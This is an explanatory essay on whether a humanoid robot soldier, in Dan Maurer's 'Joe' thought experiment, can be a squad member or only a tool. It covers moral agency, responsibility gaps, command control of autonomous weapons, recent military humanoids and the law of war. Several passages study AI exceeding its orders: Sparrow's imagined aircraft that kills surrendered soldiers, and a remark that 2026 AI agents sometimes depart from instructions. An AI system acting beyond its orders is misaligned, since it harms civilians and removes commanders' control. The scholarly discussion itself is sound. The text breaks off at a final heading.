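# Can a humanlike robot soldier be a team member, or only a tool?

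## Dan Maurer's thought experiment of a robot in an infantry squad

Militaries and engineers use the term "human-machine teaming" for arranging people and autonomous systems to work on a shared task. The term does not specify whether the machine is a member of the team, as a soldier is, or equipment that the team uses. In 2017 Dan Maurer, a lawyer in the US Army, explored this question by imagining a robot named Joe in an infantry squad, a group of about nine soldiers who live and fight together. He asked how the soldiers would behave towards it.

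Maurer imagines Joe under fire and asks three questions. If the robot "covered your six" (guarded your back), would you show it gratitude? If it treated your leg after a shrapnel wound, or called in the airstrike that saved your platoon, would you honour its performance? And if shrapnel brought the robot down, would you put yourself in greater danger to help it? A reader may well say yes to gratitude and no to the rescue, because only the rescue could get a soldier killed.

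Maurer (2017) opens *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?* with these questions. The essay, named after a droid in the Star Wars films, appeared in the online Small Wars Journal on 12 May 2017. On 2 August, Maurer spoke on the same theme in London at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, then published a version that combines the talk with the essay.

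Maurer was then a major and a judge advocate (a uniformed Army lawyer). He had spent one year in Iraq leading a platoon of combat engineers and another as a brigade's senior legal counsel, and he had worked as a prosecutor. He claims no expertise in philosophy or robotics, and he writes for himself, not for the Army. He uses the robot mostly to examine the bonds between human soldiers. He expects that soldiers who think about how they would treat a machine will learn something about why they now honour and risk their lives for one another.

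### What Joe can and cannot do

Joe is short for Joint Omni-oriented e-Soldier. Such robots leave the factory labeled with letters and numbers, and the first squad to own one usually names it. Joe has two arms and two legs, stands a foot taller than everyone else and is made of ink-black metal and polymer. It can keep up with a soldier named Specialist Torres in a foot race and pass the Army's rifle test. It sees at night and through fog, dust and heavy rain. Because it never sleeps, it stands guard on long patrols, and although it cannot eat, it stays with the squad at meals. It hauls bulky loads, carries weapons, ammunition and survival gear, and serves as a mobile aid station.

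Joe's other abilities are mental, or at least appear to be. It translates, knows the history and culture of the region where the squad operates, holds a library of tactics and doctrine, and connects to a future internet. It chats with each soldier individually, understands references to popular culture and can tell a dirty joke. Sensors in the soldiers' uniforms let it detect changes in body temperature, stress or rage. It also records and transmits everything it sees and hears and everything the squad does. Joe can interpret its own operating code and knows its own design history. Maurer concludes that it perceives, has memory and is self-aware.

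Joe cannot disobey its programming, which presumably means the orders of certain humans of a certain rank. It cannot desert, hand itself over to the enemy, fake illness to avoid work, or quit. Maurer sums this up as a lack of what laymen would call free will. Joe also cannot feel the fear, pain, exhaustion, greed, jealousy, pride and peer pressure that burden its squadmates. It has no family, friends or memory of home, and its owners can turn it off. Above all, Maurer describes Joe as unable to suffer physically or mentally.

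Maurer's stipulations that Joe is "self-aware" and that it feels nothing are in tension. They are consistent if self-awareness means only that a system holds information about itself and can use it, as Joe does when it interprets its own code. If self-awareness also means that there is something it is like to be Joe, then Joe would have experiences that never felt good or bad, and Maurer does not explain such a mind. His text supports the first meaning, since he infers self-awareness from Joe's perception, memory, and access to its own code and design. He acknowledges that the whole exercise depends on how one defines consciousness.

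Joe's lack of free will is also a little unclear. In the May essay, Joe cannot surrender even if it believes it would be safer in enemy hands, so it apparently has beliefs about its own safety. Maurer adds that Joe would in all likelihood count as a "rational actor". A machine that forms a view of its own interests but can never act on it is quite different from a machine with no interests at all, and readers will probably answer the three questions differently depending on which they picture.

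Maurer introduces a droid "in no way looking human", but he gives it human limbs and a few paragraphs later discusses "human-shaped droids" with human-like voices. The robot's shape matters because he also predicts that soldiers will anthropomorphise Joe, that is, attribute human thoughts, feelings or character to it, and two arms and two legs make that easier. Readers may also sympathise with Joe partly because of its shape. A tracked vehicle with the same software would be a useful comparison.

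Finally, Maurer calls Joe "a trusted member of the squad" in the same sentence that gives its colour and height. Trust alone does not make Joe a member, since soldiers also trust their parachutes, and no one infers that a parachute is a member of the squad. The phrase is harmless as a description of how the soldiers regard Joe, but as a fact about Joe it assumes the answer to the question that the thought experiment poses.

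### Who the other is, or what the other does

Maurer's central question is whether soldiers owe duties to one another because of who the other is or because of what the other does. In an ordinary squad nobody has to choose, because the man who drags you behind a wall also has a life to lose and people waiting for him at home, and both his actions and his humanity support the same duty. Joe, the robot, does nearly everything that a good soldier does but lacks nearly everything that makes a soldier a person. Soldiers would therefore owe duties to Joe if those duties come from conduct, but not if they depend on the other being a human who can suffer and who chose to be there.

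Maurer challenges the reader who says "who, obviously" by turning to the Army's own training. Soldiers learn to say "I will never leave a fallen comrade" and "I will always place mission first". He observes that this teaching emphasizes loyalty and effort for the group, and leaves out the human qualities of the soldier in the next foxhole. Read literally, nothing in it excludes Joe. The observation is fair, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because every potential "comrade" has so far been human and the Army may simply have seen no need to specify it.

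Maurer's May essay also includes an analogy that he left out of the later version. Disney's Animal Kingdom in Florida is artificial and a game reserve in Zimbabwe is not, but he argues that what matters morally is how humanely you would treat a wounded lion in either place. He infers that the difference between real and artificial does not settle how one ought to act. This holds for the lions, but in Florida only the surroundings are artificial, and the wounded lion still feels pain. Joe is a robot on a real battlefield and, by stipulation, feels no pain.

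His account of obligation gives more support to treating Joe as a team member. He writes that an obligation, unlike a contract, may be one-sided and terribly burdensome, and brings no net benefit that one knows of and expects beforehand. On this account, a soldier could owe Joe something even if Joe could owe nothing in return, so the robot's inability to feel loyalty does not disqualify it. However, the same passage defines ethics as the obligations that one person has towards another or towards oneself, and it is uncertain whether Joe is a person.

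The two versions share most of their text but differ in emphasis. The May version asks about "who" or "what" late, among the follow-up questions. The later version asks it near the beginning, beside a new question about whether the future battlefield will change soldiers' ethics. It also adds Joe's link to the uniform sensors and lowers Joe's rifle rating from "expert", the Army's highest, to "marksman", the lowest passing grade. The rescue question becomes harder because the reader may now be exposing subordinates as well as himself. Maurer also asks about the motive: was Joe essential to your own survival, was it critical to the mission, or was it part of your team and therefore yours to protect? He adds the possibility that nobody will attempt a rescue because the factory will soon ship another Joe.

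The later version is more cautious about Joe's moral standing in one respect. In May Maurer suggested that Kant's ethics would require a wider definition of "humanity" that included Joe, but later he writes only of a plausible reason to act selflessly for a fellow member of the squad. He is bolder about Bentham, who made suffering the test of moral consideration, and now denies that Bentham would have refused respect and decency to a thing that cannot suffer. The May essay ended in questions, while the later one offers Maurer's own view. He writes that attachments to robots are "irrational" and "may be a good thing", because he would rather see soldiers grow fond of a droid than grow mechanical themselves. This is a tentative opinion about what is good for soldiers, and Maurer does not assert that anyone owes Joe anything.

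### Agents, patients and two meanings of "tool"

"Who the other is" combines several ideas that philosophers name separately. A tool is a thing that people use for their own ends, and they owe it nothing for its own sake. An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. A chess program is an agent in this sense, so the word alone doesn't imply responsibility or feeling. A moral agent can act on moral reasons, and others can rightly praise or blame it for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it something for its own sake.

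An adult soldier is both a moral agent and a moral patient. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, because it can be wronged by being hurt but can't sensibly be blamed for crying at night. Joe is difficult to classify. It acts competently, and Maurer wonders whether its designers could program it for "applied ethics", but a machine that cannot disobey may only follow instructions that happen to be moral, and never act for a moral reason. If only beings that can suffer can be wronged, Joe is not a moral patient either.

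An associative duty is one that people owe because of a relationship or shared membership, beyond what they owe to anyone. Parents owe more to their own child than to the child next door, although both children are moral patients to the same degree. A soldier who would run into gunfire for a squadmate, but not for a stranger, is probably acting on a duty of this kind. The duty depends on the relationship between the two soldiers, so it doesn't fit neatly into either half of Maurer's question, which concern who a soldier is and what he has done. Maurer comes close to this idea when he asks whether you would rescue Joe because it was part of your team.

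Soldiers also have indirect duties, which concern a thing but are owed to other people. A soldier must look after the squad's radio because the others depend on it, and if he leaves it in the rain, he wrongs them, not the radio. A duty to drag Joe out of the line of fire could be of this sort. If Joe was carrying the squad's medical supplies, the duty might even justify some risk, but Joe would still be a tool.

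Saying that soldiers must treat a robot as a tool can mean two things. One is that the robot is equipment, so anyone who thinks he owes it something is mistaken. The other is that soldiers who treat the robot as more than equipment, whatever it is, will take bad risks or make bad decisions. Either claim can be true without the other. A squad might work better with Joe if it has a name and a place at meals, even if it is only equipment. And if Joe could suffer, a commander might still have good reason to forbid rescues that get people killed.

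The two claims also need different evidence. Arguments about minds and the sources of duty bear on whether Joe is only a tool, while evidence about how soldiers behave around robots bears on whether it is wise to treat Joe as one. A person can hold one claim without the other, as Maurer seems to do. He calls attachment to Joe irrational, which suggests he thinks nothing about Joe warrants it, but he still recommends it.

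### Humanoid military robots in 2025 and 2026

Maurer set Joe in a distant future, and the robots that armed forces now test resemble it in shape but in little else. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) announced a US Army contest for prototypes "capable of working alongside Soldiers". The contest drew 103 proposals, and nine teams demonstrated their work at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026, according to Kent's *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*. Among the five winners, only Alex, from IHMC Robotics, was a whole robot; the others had built power systems, fingertip sensors and command software. Alex came out of a US Navy research program called SquadBot, according to Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2026). Its developer claims that it can move faster than 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk,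 operate for more than two hours on its battery and carry more than 15 kilograms, according to a Ukrainian report, GSMinfo's *Армія США обрала робота Alex для дослідження небезпечних місій*. The report adds that the Army has not announced any plan to buy or arm Alex, or a date for fielding it. Even on its developer's figures, Alex falls well short of Joe, which never needs rest and hauls very bulky loads.

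The Phantom MK-1, made by the San Francisco company Foundation, looks most like Joe. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) describes its casing as jet-black steel. Foundation wants the robot to use any kind of weapon, and sent two to Ukraine in February 2026 (Levytska, 2026, *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*). According to the chief executive, the pair delivered and retrieved cargo in dangerous areas (Kravchenko, *CNBC*). The trials also exposed serious technical limitations (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Robots in real war*). In December 2026 Chinese state television showed an armour-clad humanoid crawling and placing a dummy demolition charge. *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* (The Straits Times) describes another demonstration, in which an operator in a motion-tracking suit steered it. A spokesman for the arms company Norinco claims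 that the robot navigates and patrols autonomously. But the military commentator Song Zhongping judges from the footage that it still needs human control to avoid obstacles (Global Times, *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*). Three months earlier, Reuters had reviewed more than 100 Chinese documents (The Indian Express, *From dance floor to war*). The reporters found a study that modelled robots clearing a building floor by floor beside ground troops, using equipment that the researchers expected within five to ten years. They found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

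## What separates a tool, an agent and a responsible agent

"Tool" describes how people use a thing, and "agent" describes what the thing can do, so one thing can be both. A chess program is an agent, but it is also a tool, because its owner uses it to practise openings and owes it nothing. Joe may likewise choose its own actions and still be a tool. A police dog chooses where to search, and its handler uses it to find drugs, but it is more than a tool because he owes it protection from cruelty for its own sake.

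Some of the disagreement about military robots comes from a narrower use of the word "tool". *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls a robot a tool if it does exactly what its operators tell it to do and has no autonomy. By this definition, the remotely piloted drones that the US flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were tools, but Joe is not, because nobody steers its legs. The philosopher Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, calls even an autonomous weapon a tool, because nobody can rightly praise or blame it, so Joe could still be a tool in his sense.

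Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a different distinction, between "tool AI" and "agent AI", in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Both calculate which action would best serve a goal. Tool AI shows the result to its user, who decides what to do, while agent AI carries out the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user. By this distinction, Joe is tool AI when it recommends a way round a minefield and agent AI when it walks that way with the squad's ammunition, although the same software may have planned the route.

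We cannot tell from Karnofsky's division who is responsible for the result. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have misread their data and classed the vehicles as military targets. The drones only advised, but the pilot may have had no other information to act on. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, also only advises, but the human operator still has a real decision to make. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, use Corti to show that a machine can work in a life-and-death situation without being given a moral role.

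Armies have reasons to want machines that act as well as advise. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the enemy can jam a radio link, that some attacks come too fast for a human operator to respond, and that a large swarm of robots would need too many operators.

### From a rifle to a being that judges its own goals

A soldier with a rifle chooses the target and when to fire. With a guided missile, a person still chooses the target, but the missile steers itself there. With the US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s and has since been retired, people chose the type of target and the stretch of sea, and the mine selected the particular vessel. It lay in place until it detected a sound it classified as a Soviet submarine, then launched a torpedo.

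An unmanned ship with orders to neutralise whatever it classes as a threat has even more freedom, because it has to interpret the word "threat". Van Diggelen and colleagues use a similar series of examples to argue that no sharp boundary separates a machine that carries out a human's moral decision from a machine that makes its own. They think experts have to judge, case by case, how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

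Systems further along the scale pursue goals in a fuller sense. They receive an objective, such as holding a crossroads until dawn, and choose a whole course of action. They may learn as they go, and their makers may be unable to predict what they will do. A being that judges its own goals can also ask whether the crossroads is worth holding, and may conclude that it isn't. Adult humans can do this, though soldiers often cannot act on their conclusions.

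Joe belongs with the goal-pursuing systems. It understands far more than any mine and can do far more in response. Maurer writes that Joe in a sense understands its purpose, but nothing in his description suggests that Joe could judge whether a mission is worth carrying out and refuse it if not.

### Choosing the means and choosing the ends

The word "autonomous" obscures this difference because it has two senses, which the philosopher Heather Roff separates and Schieman builds on. In the first, from the Greek *autonomos*, a being governs itself by laws it gives itself. In the second, from *exousia*, it has the power or authority to act, which somebody else may have delegated. A weapon can hold delegated power to select targets without governing itself in the first sense. Before people delegate a task to a machine, they must answer the factual question of whether it can do the task to an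 agreed standard and the moral question of whether they should allow it to. Schieman therefore places responsibility with them.

He illustrates the difference with a unit that loses radio contact. Human soldiers use the purpose of the mission to work out what their commander would want, and the commander trusts them to do so. Nobody could trust Captor in this way, because it could only recognise one kind of noise and kill whatever made it. Joe carries a library of tactics and doctrine and would probably do much better. But even if Joe inferred the commander's wishes perfectly, it could not question them.

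Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) similarly argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that a machine may have a good deal of independence in how it achieves its ends, but at least one human always chooses those ends. They call this condition heteronomy, which means rule by another.

A means to one end can itself be an end, though. If a lieutenant orders Joe to hold the crossroads, Joe may decide to clear a nearby house, and it must then choose how to clear it. The argument still holds if every intermediate goal traces back to a human order. Joe's goals do, because Maurer made Joe unable to disobey. For machines that learn, the "always" in the argument is partly a prediction that training will never leave them with goals that nobody chose.

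Heteronomy alone cannot distinguish Joe from a human private, because almost everyone in an army pursues ends that somebody else has set. The private did not choose the crossroads either, but he can judge the end he has been given and sometimes refuse it.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, had already turned the idea into advice in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She argued that because people determine a robot's goals, directly or through its design, they should not describe it as a person or give it responsibility for its actions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that her case assumes human ownership, which makes the owners responsible for the robot's existence and abilities. Her conclusion is about what people ought to build, so it gives an army a reason to keep Joe a tool. That advice would be pointless if robots could only ever be tools.

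### Moral agency without an inner life

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that even moral agency requires no mind, feelings or free will. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it behaves, as a system does when it learns. They consider an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether a system qualifies depends on how detailed a description of it one uses, since a program that seems to learn may appear to just follow fixed rules to someone who can read all its code.

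Joe easily passes Floridi and Sanders's test for moral agency, provided that it learns. It can do good or harm, such as bandaging a leg or shooting a civilian, and we can tell this without knowing whether it has experiences. But Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being morally responsible. They count a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent because it does good when it finds a lost child, even though the search is a game to the dog and it bears no responsibility. They have not shown that Joe or the dog is a moral agent in the stricter sense, which requires acting on moral reasons.

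Their looser definition has the practical advantage that engineers can correct or remove a system that causes harm without first settling whether it has a mind. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that calling a machine "moral" invites its users to believe that it may care about them. They add that people have long made dangerous machines safer with guards and sensors, as on lawn mowers and lift doors, without needing to call them moral.

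### Sparrow's case that nobody would be responsible

If a machine makes its own choices but cannot answer for them, either someone else must answer for them or no one does. In 2004, Andreas Matthias named the second possibility the "responsibility gap". He was writing about machines that learn, which their makers and users could not control enough to deserve blame for what the machines do. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the worry to war.

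He imagines an aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about the target. It kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or to frighten the soldiers looking on. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

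1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it into action is not responsible either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. There is no other candidate, so armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the opening premise by arguing that it is disrespectful to kill people when nobody will answer for the decision. He thinks this treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds the practical point that courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit. He accepts that accidents happen in any war and that some deaths will be nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one to hold responsible. He thinks anti-personnel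 mines have the same defect.

The programmers are not to blame if they worked carefully and told the army about the system's limits. A machine that learns will also make choices they could not predict or control, and Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The commander's orders influence the machine but do not determine what it does. Sparrow accepts that an artillery officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target, but he denies that the comparison holds once a weapon really chooses its targets.

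The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that being responsible means being open to punishment, and that punishment must make the guilty party suffer in a way that could move us to pity. Docking a robot's wages or cutting off its internet connection would not count unless the robot suffered. He also sees a paradox, because a robot that could suffer in the required way would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare our own side's lives.

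Sparrow admits that an army could simply declare the commander responsible. He thinks this would be unfair to her, but that not doing so would be unfair to the victims. He compares the robots to child soldiers, who choose for themselves whom to shoot but understand too little to be fully responsible. He thinks there can be beings between simple weapons and full moral agents, where whoever sent them is no longer responsible for their acts and they are not fully responsible themselves.

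Joe does not fully fit Sparrow's argument, which requires a machine that can do something terrible that nobody ordered. Joe cannot disobey, so if it has standing orders to spare prisoners and kills some anyway, it must have misread the scene or misunderstood the order. If it has no such orders, the people who sent it out without them are obvious candidates for blame. There could still be a responsibility gap if Joe had learned an odd way of interpreting surrender that no test had revealed, but it would be narrower than the one Sparrow describes.

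### Schieman's reply from the role of the commander

Schieman disputes Sparrow's idea that if an act is truly one agent's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. Sparrow says an autonomous agent acts for its own ends. Schieman replies that no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war by that standard, because soldiers kill for the ends of a political community. Schieman argues that those who kill in war always share responsibility with those who direct them.

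Schieman's main example is Steven Green, a US Army private in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Before the crime he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but he stayed in service. Schieman does not excuse Green, but he argues that Green's superiors were also to blame, because they left him armed despite clear evidence that he could not tell whom he was permitted to kill. In Schieman's view, they would have been negligent even if Green had never acted.

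The law supports this view of command. After the Second World War, an American tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. The Yamashita standard holds commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes superiors liable if they had information that should have warned them of a subordinate's crime and did not take all feasible steps to stop it.

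Schieman extends this duty to machines. Captor must have had some rate of error, so naval commanders were responsible for placing it where it endangered few civilian ships, and for using it only when there was reason to sink a submarine. The more limited a system's moral abilities, the more tightly its commander has to restrict where and when it operates. Armies already do this with fire control measures, which limit shooting by place, time or type of target. With a machine as capable as Joe, he expects the commander to face a delicate choice between restricting it like a weapon and restricting it like a soldier.

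The Green case helps Schieman less than he supposes, because Green's commanders had warnings and ignored them. In Sparrow's hardest case, the commander has tested the machine, limited its use and received no warning, and the machine still commits an atrocity. A rule about what she should have known doesn't cover her. Schieman answers the charge of unfairness with "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. That may be a good reason to make her answerable, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong.

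He also insists that the blame for Green's superiors is separate from the blame for Green. If so, replacing Green with a robot does not automatically move his share of the blame to them. Schieman could respond that no such share then exists, just as no share of the blame belongs to a shell that falls short. The dispute with Sparrow therefore depends on whether a machine's selection of a target is enough like a soldier's decision that someone has to answer for that decision in particular. The answer is surely no for Captor, but it is much less obvious for a robot that reasons about prisoners and guards.

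Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that we can accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers may build a bridge to withstand the worst storm in 500 years, and if a worse one destroys it, nobody need be at fault. Simpson and Müller think an army may likewise use autonomous weapons if they endanger non-combatants less than an all-human force would and if the risk is as low as technology allows. Sparrow tolerates accidents, so he would have to explain why a robot's rare and unforeseeable error is worse than a bridge's collapse. His explanation is that the robot chose, but this is much less convincing if Joe's choices are only the operation of a very complicated mechanism.

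Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also draws on the chain of command to dispute Sparrow. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that they are no different in this from weapons people already accept.

### Machines that seem to understand more than they do

Schieman takes seriously an objection about machines that fall between today's weapons and full moral agents. Such a machine acts intelligently and seems to notice what matters morally, but it misses some of it, and its competence makes the gaps hard to find. He calls this potentially the worst case for a commander. A squad might overestimate a machine like Joe, which jokes with each soldier and reads their stress through their uniforms.

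Schieman compares these machines to teenagers. An adolescent can work and drive but is worse than an adult at recognising other people's emotions and controlling impulses. The law therefore grants teenagers some permissions and withholds others, partly to protect them and everyone else, and partly so that they can learn. He draws two rules for autonomous weapons from this. The first is that people should estimate a machine's moral abilities conservatively and permit it to do less than it can. The second is that they should guard against the worst outcomes with fail-safes, limits on munitions and standards for safety testing, and should never let such a machine carry nuclear weapons.

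The US Navy already follows the conservative rule with Aegis, a system that defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Aegis can find and shoot down targets with no human decision, but Navy policy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence, when a target is too close for a person to react and is unlikely to be an airliner. Against distant threats, Aegis recommends targets and a human controller decides. In Karnofsky's terms, the Navy uses Aegis as a tool AI at long range and an agent AI at short range.

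Only part of the comparison with teenagers carries over. Adults give a sixteen-year-old some freedom for her own sake and because she will grow up. If Joe cannot suffer and has no life of its own to lead, an army would give it more freedom only because that was useful. Parents and courts also have long experience with teenagers and know roughly which mistakes to expect. A new kind of machine may fail in ways unlike any human failing, so Schieman's caution should probably be greater for robots.

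Schieman and Sparrow both compare robots to young people but reach opposite conclusions. Schieman compares them to teenagers whom adults supervise, and Sparrow to children whom adults have armed and let loose. Yet recruiting children under fifteen as soldiers is a war crime, and the adult who does it is guilty even though he does not control each shot. Similarly, we could blame a commander for sending out a robot that nobody understood, without claiming that she chose its victims. This supports Schieman's position when someone was reckless, but it does not give us anyone to blame when everyone took reasonable care.

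A commander also needs a real chance to exercise control. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against systems that hand a decision to someone with too little time or information to make it, who then becomes a scapegoat for poor design. They distinguish control in advance, through planning and orders, from control at the moment of action. A planner has time to think but may not know that a family will be in the building, while an officer watching at the time may know about the family but have only two seconds to respond.

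### Blaming the robot itself

Schieman and Sparrow both assume that the machine cannot be at fault, but The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this. The essay describes a future military robot that feels no pain but has "machine guilt". When people criticise the robot, it registers that it did wrong and how badly, and it changes how it will judge similar situations. The essay argues that any robot able to work well among people would need something similar, because people also learn what is acceptable partly from one another's disapproval.

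On this account, such a robot could deserve blame because blame would serve its usual purpose. We blame wrongdoers to mark their acts as wrong and to tell them so, in the hope that they will admit it and change. The robot could understand the message, acknowledge the fault and report that it had changed. Punishing it might also deter other robots, restore trust or express condemnation. The essay concedes that if punishment must by definition harm someone, then disabling this robot is only something like punishment. But it argues that we punish people mostly for the good effects, and that wanting to see wrongdoers in pain doesn't help us judge what is just.

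If the argument works, Schieman is wrong that humans alone are responsible for what such a machine does. His claim about commanders would still hold, since he already accepts that a soldier's guilt does not cancel a superior's. The argument would undermine more of Sparrow's position, because a robot could then be responsible without suffering and without being a person whose death we would have to mourn.

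The argument is weakest where it moves from correction to blame. A spam filter also revises its behaviour when you mark a message as junk, and nobody thinks it deserves a reprimand. The imagined robot labels its error as a moral one, but that doesn't obviously mean it understands what was wrong. The essay itself raises the possibility of robots that revise their judgments as soon as someone tells them of a mistake, and punishing those robots would have only symbolic value for the people watching.

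We also can't rely on people's readiness to blame machines as evidence that machines are responsible. The essay recounts a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie, controlled by experimenters out of sight, wrongly told participants that they had found too few items in a game. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the participants held the robot accountable to some degree.

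If a robot can deserve blame for shooting a prisoner, it can presumably deserve credit for saving a life. People would owe that credit to the robot itself, so it would no longer be merely a tool, even if it felt nothing. It is doubtful that Joe meets the conditions, because Maurer does not mention anything like machine guilt, and a robot that only carries out its programming seems a poor candidate for blame or credit.

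### Refusing an order and being unable to quit

Suppose a squad leader tells Specialist Torres to shoot a prisoner who has surrendered. Torres must refuse, because international law requires soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, which are orders that any reasonable person would recognise as illegal. A soldier who obeys such an order cannot use it as a defence. In 1971 a US court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he claimed to have followed orders. If the squad leader gives Joe the same command, and Joe is programmed to obey him, Joe will shoot the prisoner.

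An army could program Joe to reject such orders. This would be a sensible precaution, but Joe would then be obeying whoever wrote the rule instead of the squad leader, and the rule would fail in cases the programmers had not foreseen. AI agents in 2026 sometimes depart from their instructions, but not on moral grounds.

A Joe that could refuse for reasons would recognise that the man's surrender counts against shooting him, and it would apply the same reasoning to situations nobody had listed. It would change its mind if it saw the prisoner pulling the pin from a grenade. This Joe would come close to being a moral agent, and a commander could share responsibility with it roughly as she does with Torres. She would also have to accept that it might sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, as human soldiers do.

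The reason an agent can't do otherwise matters more here than the inability itself. A woman of settled character may be unable to bring herself to shoot a prisoner, and we admire her for it because her inability comes from her own grasp of why the act is wrong. Joe can't disobey because its makers built it that way, and it would follow a wicked order as surely as a decent one.

Justin Watt, a private in Green's company, shows what Joe lacks even when it behaves well. Watt pieced together what had happened to the al-Janabi family and reported it while serving under arms alongside the killers. Joe would also have reported the crime if it had been there, because it transmits everything it sees, as a camera would. Watt knew the danger and could have kept quiet, but he decided that the killers had to answer for what they did.

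Maurer treats Joe's inability to disobey and its inability to quit as a single matter of free will, but they are better taken separately. Being unable to quit is no evidence that Joe is a tool. A conscript who walks away may be imprisoned, and in some wars armies have shot men for leaving. Most volunteers cannot leave in the middle of a tour either. Nobody concludes that these soldiers are equipment, because they can still judge their orders, must refuse criminal ones, and can suffer if others mistreat them.

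The conscript could desert if he were willing to risk punishment, whereas Joe cannot desert at all. Walker-Munro and Assaad draw the same contrast in a factory, where a human worker may strike or slow down and risk dismissal, but a robot's programming gives it no such flexibility. This difference bears on what loyalty means, because a soldier who stays when he could have run has done something that Joe cannot do. But being unable to desert would not make a being a tool if it could suffer. If the army altered a man's brain so that he could never desert, it would have wronged him, and he would still be owed everything that other soldiers are owed.

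### How the law of war classes an autonomous robot

The law of war treats an armed autonomous system as a weapon and has no category for a robot squad member. The law's duties fall on people. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual says the rules on telling soldiers from civilians and on avoiding excessive civilian harm bind persons, not weapons. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires a legal review. In 2019, the states in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons agreed on a list of principles, which say that accountability cannot pass to machines and warn against anthropomorphising them.

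Joe would therefore have none of a soldier's legal protections. If the enemy captured it, it would be war booty, not a prisoner of war. If it dropped its rifle and raised its arms, the rule against attacking people who surrender would not cover it, although the rule would still cover Torres beside it.

This determines how courts would handle Joe today, but not whether anyone could wrong it. Legal systems once classed enslaved people as property and were mistaken about what those people were. The law's treatment of robots may well be correct, but it has to be justified by facts about the robots.

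Calling Joe a weapon also does not guarantee that a court could punish someone for what it did. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. If Joe killed civilians through an error that nobody intended and no commander had reason to expect, prosecutors might have no one to charge. The state that deployed it could still owe compensation, because a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty.

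## What it takes to belong to a team

Although the law of war treats Joe as a weapon, a squad could give it a job that a soldier would otherwise do. Whether this makes Joe a member of the team depends on what a team is. Psychologists and engineers usually define a team by how its members work together. Some philosophers think this leaves out what matters most, which is what the members intend together or have committed themselves to.

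### Teams defined by how their members work

In *There is No “AI” in Teams*, Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021) define a team as three or more members who interact, share goals, depend on one another and have different roles. A boundary must also separate the team from everyone else. They accept that an AI system can be a member if at least two other members are human.

A team member needs its own view of what the team is trying to achieve, and it must tell the others when an order conflicts with that aim. A voice assistant such as Alexa does not qualify, because it only responds to commands and is a resource the team shares. A rescue vehicle, for example, might have orders to search one place while its sensors suggest that survivors are somewhere else. It should report this, but Carter-Browne and colleagues also want it never to disobey a direct order. By their standard, Joe's inability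 to disobey does not rule out membership.

Joe fits this definition quite well. It belongs to one squad, it has jobs such as standing guard and carrying ammunition, and the soldiers rely on it to do them. Maurer doesn't say whether Joe would point out that an order defeated its own purpose, but a robot with a library of tactics presumably could.

Other researchers define a team differently. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, counts one person and one machine as a team if they depend on each other and the machine has its own role. *Teammates Instead of Tools* calls one person monitoring four software agents a team. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the closest kind of collaboration, which includes a social bond. Joe easily meets the looser definitions, but it meets the last one only if a bond felt by the humans alone is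 enough.

### Ten challenges for a machine team player

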